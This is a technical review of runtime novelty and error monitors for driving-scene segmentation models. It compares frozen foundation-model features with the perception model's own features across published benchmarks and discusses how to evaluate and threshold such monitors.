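The published results don't settle this dispute. On the obstacle track, the detector of Hölle and colleagues, which was trained on outliers, has an AP of 91.07, slightly above PixOOD's 88.90. On the filtered Lost and Found images, whose boxes and pallets differ a lot from COCO's objects, PixOOD has the higher AP (85.07 against 80.90), as one would expect if training on outliers helps most with similar outliers. But to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels in those images, PixOOD has to flag 4.46% of the normal pixels, while the other detector has to flag only 1.20%.

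## Do frozen features beat the perception model's own?

PixOOD does well with frozen DINOv2 features, but that doesn't show that a monitor needs a separate encoder. The perception model already computes features for every frame, and a monitor could apply the same distances to those. A fair test would change only the source of the weights and keep the images, reference set, architecture, layer and distance the same. Segmentation models usually start from a general-purpose encoder that is then trained further on driving labels. The cleanest test would score the same frames with the encoder from before and after that training, so any difference would come from the driving labels.

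Either the frozen copy of the network or the one trained for perception could be better at detecting novel objects. Training on 19 classes rewards a network for giving all walls similar features, which makes the familiar clusters tighter and could make a novel object, such as a crate, stand out more. But that training doesn't reward the network for representing what distinguishes a crate from a wall, so the crate's features may end up inside the wall cluster. The relevant studies all change something besides the weights, so they don't isolate the effect of training.

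### The segmentation model against other ResNet-50s

Keser and colleagues compared their frozen encoders with seven scores computed from a Cityscapes-trained DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network with a ResNet-50 encoder. The next table compares two of these scores with results for frozen ResNet-50 encoders. Each number is a frame-level FPR95, the share of novel frames accepted as familiar.

| Features | Score | Lost and Found | Synthetic objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
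|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation model | nearest neighbour | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Segmentation model | GradNorm | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| ImageNet labels | flow | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CLIP | mixture | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| CLIP | flow | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

For CLIP's flow in dense fog, the table again uses the value from the benchmark's full results.

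On Lost and Found, nearest-neighbour scoring on the segmentation model's features gives 0.78 and a flow on CLIP's gives 0.52. The frozen encoder's apparent advantage of 0.26 could come from the features or the scoring method, because Keser and colleagues fit no flow or mixture to the segmentation model's features and compute no nearest-neighbour distances on CLIP's. Changing the scoring method alone can make a difference this large, since replacing nearest neighbours with GradNorm on the same segmentation model lowers the value from 0.78 to 0.43.

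The benchmark's cosine scores allow a slightly better comparison because they are about as simple as nearest-neighbour distance. With average similarity, the FPR95 on Lost and Found is 0.49 for CLIP's ResNet-50, 0.70 for the ImageNet-trained one and 0.87 for DINO's. The first two therefore beat the segmentation model's 0.78 without a flow, but DINO's does not. Freezing is thus not an advantage in itself, and the encoder's pretraining seems to matter more.

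Keser and colleagues suggest that nearest-neighbour scoring does poorly because feature similarity is unreliable when scenes vary a lot in content. That can't be the whole explanation, because cosine similarity also measures feature similarity and works much better on CLIP's features.

Another possible cause is the way a segmentation model represents a frame. It learns to label each location and has no class token, so scoring a frame requires combining many local features into one vector. If Keser and colleagues averaged them, a crate covering 0.1% of the locations would contribute only 0.1% of the average. Both networks are called ResNet-50, but CLIP's version ends in an attention layer that learns to combine the locations into a feature for matching with a caption.

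### Why the segmentation model's gradients reveal fog

GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would change if one gradient step pushed its output towards equal probabilities for all classes. Let $x$ be the feature that enters the output layer, $p_j$ the probability of class $j$, and $C$ the number of classes. For the weights of that layer, the sum of the absolute gradients is

$$S=\Big(\sum_i |x_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_j \big|p_j-\tfrac1C\big|\Big)$$

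The first factor measures the size of the feature, and the second measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Familiar inputs tend to have high values of both, so a low $S$ marks an input as novel.

With 19 classes, the second factor is 36/19 ≈ 1.89 when the network is certain of one class and 34/19 ≈ 1.79 when it splits its probability equally between two. This change lowers $S$ by only about 6%, whereas halving every value in the feature halves $S$. Fog reduces contrast, which probably weakens the responses of a network trained on clear images, so $S$ can fall even if the predictions remain confident.

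This would also explain why nearest-neighbour scoring misses 88% of the foggy frames while GradNorm, on the same network, misses 6%. The nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues first scales every feature to unit length. If fog shrank all the values in a feature by the same factor, scaling would remove the change. Keser and colleagues don't test this explanation, but repeating the nearest-neighbour score without the scaling would be an easy check.

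In dense fog, GradNorm scores 0.06, clearly better than a flow on features from CLIP's ResNet-50 (0.23) or an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 (0.25). This favours signals from the perception model, but it doesn't show that the model's features are better for measuring distance, because GradNorm also uses an output layer trained on driving labels, which the frozen encoders lack. To make the comparison fair, one could train an output layer on each frozen encoder with the same 19 classes and compute GradNorm there too.

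GradNorm beats the frozen ResNet-50s but not every frozen encoder, since Grounding DINO's Swin-B with a flow misses none of the same foggy frames. Keser and colleagues test GradNorm only on synthetic fog and rain, not on ACDC's real weather. They also describe the familiar data in this comparison as the Cityscapes training set. If they used those images as familiar test frames, the segmentation model may have responded unusually strongly to them, which would inflate GradNorm's results.

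GradNorm is less convincing for obstacles. Its FPR95 of 0.43 on Lost and Found is better than CLIP's with a flow but worse than CLIP's with a mixture. On the synthetic objects, its AUROC is 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Keser and colleagues suggest that inserted objects don't change the gradients much. But the synthetic objects appear in Cityscapes scenes, while the real obstacles often lie in car parks or industrial areas, so GradNorm may have been reacting mainly to the background on Lost and Found.

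### Nearest neighbours inside a trained segmentation model

Galesso and colleagues avoid having to combine locations by scoring each one separately. They use segmentation models with four kinds of encoder, all pretrained on ImageNet. They then train the models on Cityscapes labels, except for tests on StreetHazards, a synthetic driving dataset with its own training images. The ViT-S and ViT-B encoders start from DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, so they don't have the advantage of a larger pretraining dataset.

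For the transformers, there is a choice of features within a single block. Each self-attention layer multiplies every patch vector by three learned matrices, giving a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer then mixes the values of all patches, with weights that depend on how well the queries match the keys:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

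Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight of patch $j$ in the new vector for patch $i$, and $d$ is the length of a key. Training therefore shapes the keys for comparison with other vectors, which may make them suitable for a distance score.

The next table, from the supplement by Galesso and colleagues, shows the average precision of nearest-neighbour scoring on RoadAnomaly. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and MiT combines attention with convolution.

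| Encoder | Feature | AP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | output of stage 3 of 4 | 25.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | output of stage 3 of 4 | 32.5 |
| MiT-B2 | output of the last stage | 48.6 |
| MiT-B2 | queries in the last stage | 79.4 |
| ViT-B | output of the last layer | 71.6 |
| ViT-B | keys in the last layer | 85.4 |

The third stage works best in both convolutional networks. ResNet-50's first stage has a finer grid but an AP of only 16.9. Its last stage has more abstract features but a very coarse grid, and its AP is 21.2. In the transformers, using the keys or queries instead of the block's output raises AP by 14 points for ViT-B and 31 for MiT-B2, with no change to the weights. Comparing keys from one network with block outputs from another could therefore be badly misleading.

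Small differences in these numbers aren't reliable. For ResNet-50 on the same dataset, the main paper reports 27.81 and the supplement reports 25.6. For ConvNeXt-T, they report 40.89 and 32.5.

The choice of distance matters less than the choice of feature. For ViT-B, Euclidean distance gives an AP of 85.83, the sum of absolute differences 85.29 and cosine similarity 80.71. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a feature vector, so length evidently carries some information about novelty in this model, as it may for GradNorm in fog.

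### Frozen or trained on driving labels?

Galesso and colleagues also come closest to the fair test. They apply their nearest-neighbour method to DINO and iBOT, two base-sized vision transformers trained without any labels, including those of Cityscapes. iBOT adds the prediction of hidden patches to DINO's training, as DINOv2 later did. On RoadAnomaly, AP is 67.83 with DINO and 55.28 with iBOT, compared with 85.4 for the keys of the segmentation model's ViT-B. When set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, the frozen encoders also flag 19% to 20% of normal pixels, while the segmentation model flags about 8%.

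Here the perception model's own features perform much better than the frozen ones. The ResNet-50 comparison on Lost and Found suggested the opposite. Both sets of features were tested with the same images and distance, and the architectures are approximately the same, but the pretraining differs. The segmentation model started from DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet labels, so its lead could come from those labels, from Cityscapes or from both. Testing DeiT before its training on Cityscapes would separate the two effects. One could also train DINO on Cityscapes and compare it with its frozen copy.

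The comparison also depends on which layer the features come from. Galesso and colleagues use keys by default for transformers but don't specify the feature type in their table of self-supervised results. If DINO's result came from its block outputs, it should be compared with the segmentation model's 71.6, and most of the gap would disappear.

These results also don't show how DINOv2 would do. It learned from a much larger and more varied collection than DINO, but iBOT's lower score shows that adding hidden-patch training doesn't guarantee better novelty detection. PixOOD offers only an indirect comparison. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, its joint model on frozen DINOv2 features has an AP of 86.00. Galesso and colleagues reach 88.9 with a segmentation model's ViT-B, adding a score based on the model's outputs to the neighbour distance. On the obstacle track, PixOOD's joint model leads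 82.61 to 72.70. But PixOOD also has a finer grid and a trained decision rule, and Galesso and colleagues name coarse resolution as a weakness of their method for small objects.

### Does the architecture matter more?

On RoadAnomaly, the choice of architecture changes the result more than the choice between frozen and trained features. The ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S segmentation models were both trained on Cityscapes and both produce 384-dimensional features, but nearest-neighbour scoring has an AP of 40.89 with the first and 79.47 with the second, a difference of almost 39 points. Moving to the trained ViT-B adds 18 points over frozen DINO and 30 over frozen iBOT. Even the frozen transformers do better than the convolutional segmentation models' own features.

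Architecture also has a large effect on StreetHazards, where AP is 15.30 for ResNet-50, 20.30 for ConvNeXt-T, 37.33 for MiT-B2 and 45.69 for ViT-S. A separate frozen transformer may therefore help if the car's perception model is convolutional, but may help less, or not at all, if that model is already a transformer.

Galesso and colleagues attribute part of the difference to attention heads. A transformer layer divides its features into groups, called heads, and computes separate attention weights for each. The team trained versions of ViT-S with different numbers of heads while keeping the total feature length at 384. They also divided ConvNeXt's features into groups that the network processed separately. These versions had no pretrained weights in their last stages, which lowered their overall accuracy.

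| Heads or groups | ViT-S, AP | ConvNeXt-T, AP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 31 |
| 2 | 69 | 39 |
| 3 | 71 | 44 |
| 4 | 69 | 37 |
| 6 | 80 | 34 |

The transformer's segmentation accuracy also rose with the number of heads, so better training in general may explain part of its gain. ConvNeXt's accuracy hardly changed, which makes its improvement from 31 to 44 clearer evidence that grouping helps. But ConvNeXt with three groups only matches the transformer with one head, so grouping doesn't explain the entire difference between the two models.

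Galesso and colleagues connect this to the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of distances to become more alike as features get longer. For two random vectors with $d$ independent, normally distributed coordinates, the standard deviation of their squared distance is $\sqrt{2/d}$ of its mean. This is 71% for 4 coordinates but only 7% for 384, so the nearest reference feature is hardly closer than an average one. The coordinates of real features are not independent, and they found that neighbour distances still separated anomalies well. Shortening the features helped ConvNeXt but not ViT-S, so long features may particularly hurt convolutional networks.

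Choosing the perception model for its segmentation accuracy doesn't solve this problem. ConvNeXt-T is the best segmentation model of the group on Cityscapes, with a mean overlap of 81% between predicted and true regions, compared with 72% for ViT-S, but its features are much worse for novelty detection. One model can do both well, however. ViT-L, a larger transformer, scores 80% on segmentation and has an AP of 85.9 on novelty detection.

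Longer training can also hurt novelty detection. Galesso and colleagues observe that detection of unfamiliar objects varies a lot during training and usually peaks before segmentation accuracy does. They attribute the later decline to overconfidence. If a team retrains its perception model, a monitor based on that model's features needs new reference features and a new test, even if the architecture stays the same. Retraining the perception model doesn't change the features of a frozen encoder.

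I would not treat the importance of architecture as a general rule. For whole frames on Lost and Found, the FPR95 of Keser and colleagues' frozen ResNet-50s ranges from 0.36 with CLIP to 0.80 with DINO, taking each model's best score. Training makes a very large difference here, even though the architectures are nearly the same.

### Outputs alongside features

A monitor with access to the perception model can also use its outputs. Galesso and colleagues combine neighbour distance with a score based on the logits $\ell_c$, $-\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$, which is high when the logits for all classes are low. They use the training images to scale both scores to a common range, then add them. Adding the output score evidently helps most when distance alone performs poorly. On RoadAnomaly, it raises ConvNeXt-T's AP from 40.89 to 46.74, but ViT-S's only from 79.47 to 79.78. On StreetHazards, it lowers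 ViT-S's AP from 45.69 to 43.89, although the paper describes the combination as consistently better.

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) also combines features with outputs. Both come from a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, although the title might suggest a frozen general-purpose encoder. The model's encoder is InternImage, a large convolutional network whose filters can adjust where they sample the image. "Training-free" means only that the method detects anomalies without further training.

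The method divides the third-block features of each test image into five clusters with K-means. It then flags a whole cluster if the highest logit is below 1.5 at more than 30% of its pixels. A small crate clustered with a large area of road can't reach 30% by itself, so the method misses it. The method has no reference set of familiar features and uses the features only to group pixels.

On RoadAnomaly's 60 images, the larger version has an AP of 50.02, while Nayal and colleagues list 85.60 for the combined score of Galesso and colleagues. Since both methods use features from a segmentation model, this comparison doesn't test whether freezing the encoder helps, but it does show that a large modern encoder isn't enough if the score uses its features poorly.

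### Evidence from image classification

GROOD, the predecessor of PixOOD's decision rule, was tested on more kinds of novelty, but its comparison is further from the fair test. In *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*, Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues (2023) use a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 and nothing from a network trained for the task. They need the task's labels only to train a linear classifier on CLIP's features and to compute each class's mean feature. They mostly compare GROOD with published results for networks trained on the familiar classes.

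The next table compares GROOD's AUROC, in percent, with the best competing result they list for each test.

| Test | GROOD | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 familiar classes and 4 novel | 97.76 | 95.00 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 familiar classes and 180 novel | 94.18 | 83.00 |
| House-number digits, 6 familiar and 4 novel | 76.14 | 97.10 |
| Aircraft variants, hard split | 54.18 | 82.30 |

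The frozen CLIP encoder has a large advantage on TinyImageNet's everyday objects, but it is much bigger than many of the competing networks and learned from far more images, so these results can't isolate the effect of freezing. The paper's only comparison of similar architectures is among three frozen encoders: an ImageNet-trained ViT-L/16, CLIP's ViT-L/14 and the ViT-L/14 of DIHT, another model trained on images with captions. On tests that mix new classes with a new visual style, distance to the nearest class mean accepts 69.34% of novel images as known with the ImageNet-trained encoder, 8.62% with CLIP and 4.26% with DIHT. With a linear classifier, the rates are 21.20%, 8.73% and 2.68%, so the gap between the ImageNet-trained encoder and the other two is smaller. A trained layer can partly make up for weaker features by selecting the useful directions, which a plain distance can't do.

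We learn more about the value of task training from the failures. The house-number images often include other digits beside the one to be classified. Vojíř and colleagues suggest that CLIP's feature reflects all of them because CLIP was trained on many images containing text. A network trained on the task can learn to ignore the extra digits. A frozen encoder in a car could have a similar problem with shop signs or advertisements, which may change a frame's feature without affecting how the car should drive.

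In the aircraft test, familiar and novel classes can differ only in the variant of an aircraft model. Vojíř and colleagues regard this partly as a weakness of the benchmark, because some categories don't correspond to clear visual differences. But the best competitor reaches 82.30, so the images must contain usable differences. Even for the familiar aircraft, the classifier on CLIP's features identifies only 70.8% correctly, compared with 91.7% for that competitor. These details are apparently hard to recover from the frozen features, so a novelty score on the same features can't be expected to detect them.

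## Does a novelty score predict the perception model's errors?

Most of the results so far measure how well a score separates unusual frames from familiar ones, but a driving system needs to detect when its perception model is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should therefore judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it stops, not by the unusual inputs it finds.

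### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues call an input out of model scope if the model is wrong on it. If $f$ is the model and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, the model's scope is

$$D_f=\{x \mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect error monitor accepts every input in $D_f$ and rejects all others. Retraining the model changes $D_f$, so it also changes which inputs the monitor should reject. A perfect novelty detector accepts every input from the training distribution and rejects all others, even those the model handles well.

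Suppose a car records 1,000 frames, of which 100 are novel. The perception model fails on 30 of the novel frames and 45 of the 900 familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector flags all the novel frames and no others, so it catches 30 of the 75 failures and also flags 70 frames that the model handles correctly. Its AUROC is 1 for novelty but 0.66 for failures.

Novelty predicts failure in this example, since the model fails on 30% of the novel frames and 5% of the familiar ones. Rejecting the novel frames lowers the failure rate among accepted frames from 7.5% to 5%. To lower it further, the score would also have to rank familiar frames by how hard they are for the model, which novelty benchmarks don't test. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) treats errors on familiar data as a separate threat that a monitor should handle.

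Guérin and colleagues also object that novelty has no clear boundary. When they brighten the CIFAR-10 test images, a classifier's accuracy falls from 93.7% to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. If images at factor 2 count as novel, a perfect novelty detector discards about four correct predictions for every wrong one. If they don't, the detector accepts all the errors caused by the brightening.

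### Testing monitors against errors

To see how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues built 27 test sets from three collections of small images. Each set combines familiar images with one kind of threat: new classes, a change in appearance such as blur, or an adversarial attack, which alters an image slightly to make the classifier fail. Pairing each set with two classifiers gives 54 scenarios.

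They first simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known origin of each image. On the sets with new classes, all of its alarms were justified, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for an image from a new class. Even so, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, because it accepted every familiar image that the classifier got wrong. It did worse on changes in appearance and on attacks.

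The 93% figure depends heavily on how many novel images the test contains. If half the images are novel and the classifier gets 7% of the familiar ones wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches 1/1.07 ≈ 93% of the errors. If only one image in a hundred is novel, it catches 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.07) ≈ 13%. Strange objects are rare on most roads, so tests with many novel images probably make novelty detection look more useful than it would be in a car.

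Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, once by the novel images they detected and once by the perception model's errors they detected, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and rejects anything outside them, had clearly the highest recall for errors but not for novel images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its novelty results could therefore pick the wrong one for detecting errors.

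*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that, on images with artificial weather, the highest softmax probability of a classifier built on DINOv2 predicts the classifier's errors with an AUROC of 0.86. The highest logit reaches 0.80, and the energy score, which combines all the logits, reaches 0.78. The latter two are common novelty scores, and Keser and colleagues use them as baselines.

The softmax can do better here because its probability reflects how close the decision was, and close decisions are often wrong. The size of the logits partly reflects how typical the input is. If the two highest logits are 10 and 9.8 and the rest are negligible, the classifier gives its answer a probability of only 55%, even though the highest logit is large. If the two highest are 5 and 1, the highest logit is half as large, but the probability is 98%.

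All six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared use the classifier's own features or outputs. The results are a good reason to test whether novelty scores from frozen encoders predict errors, but they don't show how well those scores would do so.

### Is there still a case for testing novelty?

A defender of novelty tests can reply that errors are harder to define than Guérin and colleagues suggest. Labelling an error requires a correct answer, which exists only for known classes, and the label applies to only one fixed model. A novelty test requires two collections of images but no pixel labels, and its result for a frozen encoder stays the same when a supplier updates the perception model.

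Failure is even harder to define for segmentation. A classifier is either right or wrong about an image, but a segmentation model gets some pixels wrong in practically every frame. Deciding how many pixels must be wrong, and where, for a frame to count as a failure is as subjective as deciding how much fog makes a frame novel.

The result of an error test depends on the perception model as well as the monitor. *U-SEG* (2026), a study of uncertainty in segmentation, describes failure detection as "very sensitive to segmentation performance". In that study, DINOv2 is the encoder inside the segmentation model, and its weaker segmentation on Cityscapes probably contributed to weaker failure detection. Two monitors are therefore comparable only if they are tested on the same perception model.

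These are good reasons to keep novelty tests, but not to leave out error tests. Guérin and colleagues stress that the difference lies in the evaluation, so a team can test any existing novelty score against errors without changing the score. After updating the perception model, the team only has to rerun it on the same labelled frames. These reasons are also weakest for fog, rain and foreign streets, where most objects belong to known classes and labelled images exist.

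The same paper describes a simple way to give a novelty monitor some information about the model. A classifier usually misclassifies a few of its training images (127 of 50,000 in one case), and Guérin and colleagues remove these before fitting the monitor. With Outside-the-Box, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

One could likewise build a frozen encoder's reference set without the driving frames that the perception model segments badly. The benefit may be smaller, because a frame that the perception model gets wrong may look quite ordinary in a separate encoder's features. The misclassified images tended to be outliers in the classifier's own features, so they stretched the boxes.

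### Filtering Indian streets

Keser and colleagues came closest to testing, on driving data, whether frozen features predict errors. They applied three versions of DeepLabV3+ trained on Cityscapes to the Indian Driving Dataset. They ranked the Indian images by similarity to Cityscapes, using Grounding DINO's Swin-B encoder with a flow, and measured segmentation quality on the most similar 75%, 50% and 25%.

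The main measure is the mean overlap, or mIoU. For each class, it divides the number of pixels the model labels correctly by the number that belong to the class in either the prediction or the true labels, then averages over classes. Mean accuracy is the share of each class's true pixels that the model labels correctly, averaged over classes. Each cell in the table gives mIoU, then mean accuracy.

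| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58, 62.84 | 45.85, 65.10 | 34.22, 52.25 |
| 75% | 44.73, 63.62 | 46.81, 65.81 | 35.40, 53.32 |
| 50% | 46.86, 64.82 | 48.35, 66.54 | 36.59, 54.11 |
| 25% | 49.38, 65.19 | 50.52, 66.42 | 38.36, 54.02 |

The mIoU rises at every step for all three models, by 4 to 6 points in total. Keser and colleagues conclude that the monitor finds inputs with a higher risk of error even though it has no access to the segmentation model. The trend supports this, but the effect is modest and less useful for a monitor than it first appears.

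A monitor has to find the worst frames, and the score does this poorly. We can roughly estimate mIoU for each quarter of the ranking by treating it as a simple average over images, although it actually pools pixels. For ResNet-50, the estimates are 49.4 for the most familiar quarter, 44.3 for the next, 40.5 for the third and 40.1 for the least familiar. These suggest that the score mainly picks out an easy quarter and hardly separates the two hardest ones. The gap between those two is less than a point for ResNet-101 and about 2 points for MobileNetV3.

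MobileNetV3's mean accuracy is flat between the last two steps (54.11 and 54.02), and ResNet-101's falls slightly. These models don't correctly label a larger share of each class's pixels in the most familiar quarter than in the most familiar half, so the rise in mIoU must come mostly from fewer false positives relative to the size of each class.

This can happen without any improvement in the segmentation. Suppose a model finds 80% of car pixels and mistakes 2% of all other pixels for cars. If cars cover 10% of the image area, the overlap for cars is 8/(10 + 1.8) ≈ 68%. If they cover 20%, the overlap with the same error rates is 16/(20 + 1.6) ≈ 74%.

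Rare classes can distort the mean further. Suppose 18 classes have an overlap of 46 and a rare one has 5, so the mean is 43.8. If the kept images no longer contain the rare class and the calculation skips it, the mean rises to 46. If the model still predicts the missing class somewhere, the calculation may instead count it as 0, and the mean falls. Keser and colleagues don't report which classes remain at each step, so readers can't tell how much this affects their numbers without results for each class.

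The experiment also does not compare against random filtering. Random subsets of the same sizes should have about the same quality as the full set, but repeated draws would show how much mIoU varies when fewer images remain.

An even more important comparison is with the segmentation model's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2024) tests how well confidence measures find wrong pixels on Cityscapes. With a single pass through each of three segmentation models, the measures score between 0.857 and 0.934, apparently in AUROC. Those results are for familiar streets, and confidence may be less reliable in India. But if filtering by confidence raised the mIoU as much as filtering with Grounding DINO does, the separate encoder would add little unless it found different errors.

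The experiment also keeps a fixed share of the images, but a monitor in a car applies a threshold to each frame. A threshold set on Cityscapes flags nearly every Indian frame, so the monitor would treat the easiest quarter as unreliable too.

No published driving study seems to have correlated frozen-feature distance with segmentation error frame by frame. ACDC would suit this test, since its fog, rain, snow and night images have pixel labels. One would compute the correlation separately for each condition. If night frames were both more novel and harder than rainy ones, pooling them would produce a correlation even if the score didn't separate hard night frames from easy ones.

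### Choosing the threshold

For each monitor that needs a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the value that worked best in hindsight, which isn't possible on the road. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) study how to choose the threshold in advance. They use the same image collections and kinds of threat, and test four monitors on each of six classifiers.

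Each threat has four sets of images for tuning the threshold. The first contains only familiar images. The other three add images of the threat used in the test, of the eight other threats, or of all nine. The tuning also uses a record of which images the classifier got wrong, and these include some familiar images.

Tuning means trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the best value of some measure. One such measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Another is the g-mean:

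$$\text{g-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}}$$

Here recall is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects, and specificity is the share of correct predictions that it accepts.

F1 and g-mean can give opposite rankings. In the example with 1,000 frames, the perfect novelty detector catches 30 of the 75 failures with 70 needless alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.34 and a g-mean of 0.61. If another threshold caught 55 failures with 250 needless alarms, F1 would fall to 0.29 but g-mean would rise to 0.73. Neither measure includes the relative harm of a missed obstacle and an unnecessary slowdown, so an engineer would have to add that.

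When most tuning images are errors, a monitor can also get a high F1 by rejecting everything. If 75% of the images are errors, this gives 75% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.86. In 116 of 864 early experiments, tuning with F1 produced a monitor that rejected every test image. Dang and colleagues therefore repeat images from the smaller group until right and wrong predictions are roughly balanced. Even then, tuning with F1 produces more cautious monitors than tuning with the g-mean, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

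Tuning the threshold on the actual threat works best. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar images alone, using the g-mean. Adding the other threats made the g-mean on the test images worse and didn't improve F1. The reason seems to be that a mixture of threats contains both strange images that the classifier gets right and nearly normal ones that it gets wrong, so the best threshold for the mixture doesn't suit any particular threat.

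Keser and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few familiar and a few novel samples, but a threshold set with a few crates might work for other obstacles and poorly for fog. The common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions scored lower on both F1 and the g-mean than tuning with the g-mean, although it caused fewer needless rejections. These results come from small images and monitors inside the classifier, so they may not carry over to frozen features of street scenes.

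### Novelty and error monitors on one scale

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compare different kinds of monitor by their effect on errors. The perception model is a small object detector that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The detector fails on an image if it misses the runway or draws a box that overlaps too little with the true one. It fails on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images.

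They test three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range for a normal approach. The novelty monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor, like Outside-the-Box, stores boxes around the detector's internal features for correct detections and rejects detections that fall outside them.

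Dario and colleagues give three numbers for each monitor, all as shares of the whole test set. The safety gain counts the failures that the monitor rejects, the residual hazard counts the failures it accepts, and the availability cost counts the images it rejects needlessly. For the perfect novelty detector in the example with 1,000 frames, these would be 0.030, 0.045 and 0.070. The last column of the next table is the safety gain divided by the share of all images that the monitor rejects.

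| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Failures among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Novelty | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The novelty monitor has almost the same safety gain as the error monitor, but it rejects more than twice as many good images. Its safety gain of 0.041 is hardly better than chance, since rejecting the same share of images (19.1%) at random would give 0.039.

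When Dario and colleagues combine monitors, they stop about half of the failures by rejecting 41% of all images. The gains from the individual monitors nearly add up, which the researchers take as a sign that the monitors complement each other, but this would also happen if the monitors rejected images at random.

The novelty monitor is much more useful when the images are badly degraded. With the strongest noise, the detector fails on 81.6% of images, and the novelty monitor rejects every one. The error monitor rejects only 13%, and 36% of those are failures, so it does worse than random rejection. This is probably because it checks only the boxes the detector draws, so it has nothing to reject when noise hides the runway from the detector.

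The novelty monitor compares less favourably with the error monitor in the heaviest fog. The detector fails on only 29.3% of these images, but the novelty monitor rejects 95% of them. It stops nearly all the failures, with an availability cost of 0.666. The error monitor stops about a quarter of the failures, with an availability cost of 0.090, and 47% of the images it rejects are failures. Dario and colleagues suggest running the novelty monitor first to remove clearly degraded images, then using the error monitor on the rest.

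The near-chance result on normal images came from four simple image statistics, which are much cruder than a foundation model's features, so it isn't evidence against frozen encoders. It does show why engineers need to compare the failure rate among rejected images with the overall failure rate. Dario and colleagues' measures would also work for a frozen encoder in a car, once the engineers had decided which segmentation mistakes count as failures.

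## Which failures does a separate monitor catch, share or miss?

Suppose a perception model misses 1 hazard in 100 and its monitor misses 1 in 10. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same hazard in 1 case out of 1,000. If the monitor instead misses half the hazards that the perception model misses, both miss the same hazard in 1 case out of 200, five times as many.

With $A$ for a miss by the perception model and $B$ for a miss by the monitor, the joint rate is

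$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$$

Average detection scores measure how often the perception model misses a hazard, $P(A)$, and how often the monitor misses one, $P(B)$, but not how often the monitor misses a hazard that the perception model has also missed, $P(B\mid A)$. For example, if the perception model misses 100 of 10,000 hazards and the monitor misses 1,000, the monitor's detection rate is 90% whether it misses 10 or 50 of the 100 hazards that the perception model missed.

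A team has to run the monitor and the perception model on the same hazards and count the misses they share to tell these cases apart. This takes a lot of data. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 388 obstacles, so a perception model that missed 1% of them would leave only about four misses to examine.

### Do separately built networks fail separately?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often image classifiers fail on the same inputs. Even their most diverse networks, which differed in training data, architecture and starting weights, had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. If two networks each fail on 1% of inputs, that correlation means both fail on about 0.6%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent.

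Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Showing the networks different projections of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the networks were still far from independent.

These experiments used small academic datasets, so 0.60 isn't an estimate for cars. A novelty monitor and a perception model may also have less similar misses because they do different jobs. But even a low correlation can matter. In the example where the perception model misses 1% and the monitor misses 10%, the correlation is 0.13 when the monitor fails to catch half of the perception model's misses, and 0.30 when it catches none of them.

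Independence also affects how much testing a safety case needs. Under Gottschalk and colleagues' formulas, a team needs about 3 million failure-free cases to show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 case in a million. If two parts fail independently, the team only needs to show that each fails on fewer than 1 case in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 failure-free cases per part. A team that assumes independence without checking it could do far too little testing.

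### Unknown objects that resemble known classes

A separate encoder should help most when the perception model gives an unknown object nearly the same feature as a known class. This is called feature collapse. An encoder $f$ avoids it if different inputs always get sufficiently different features:

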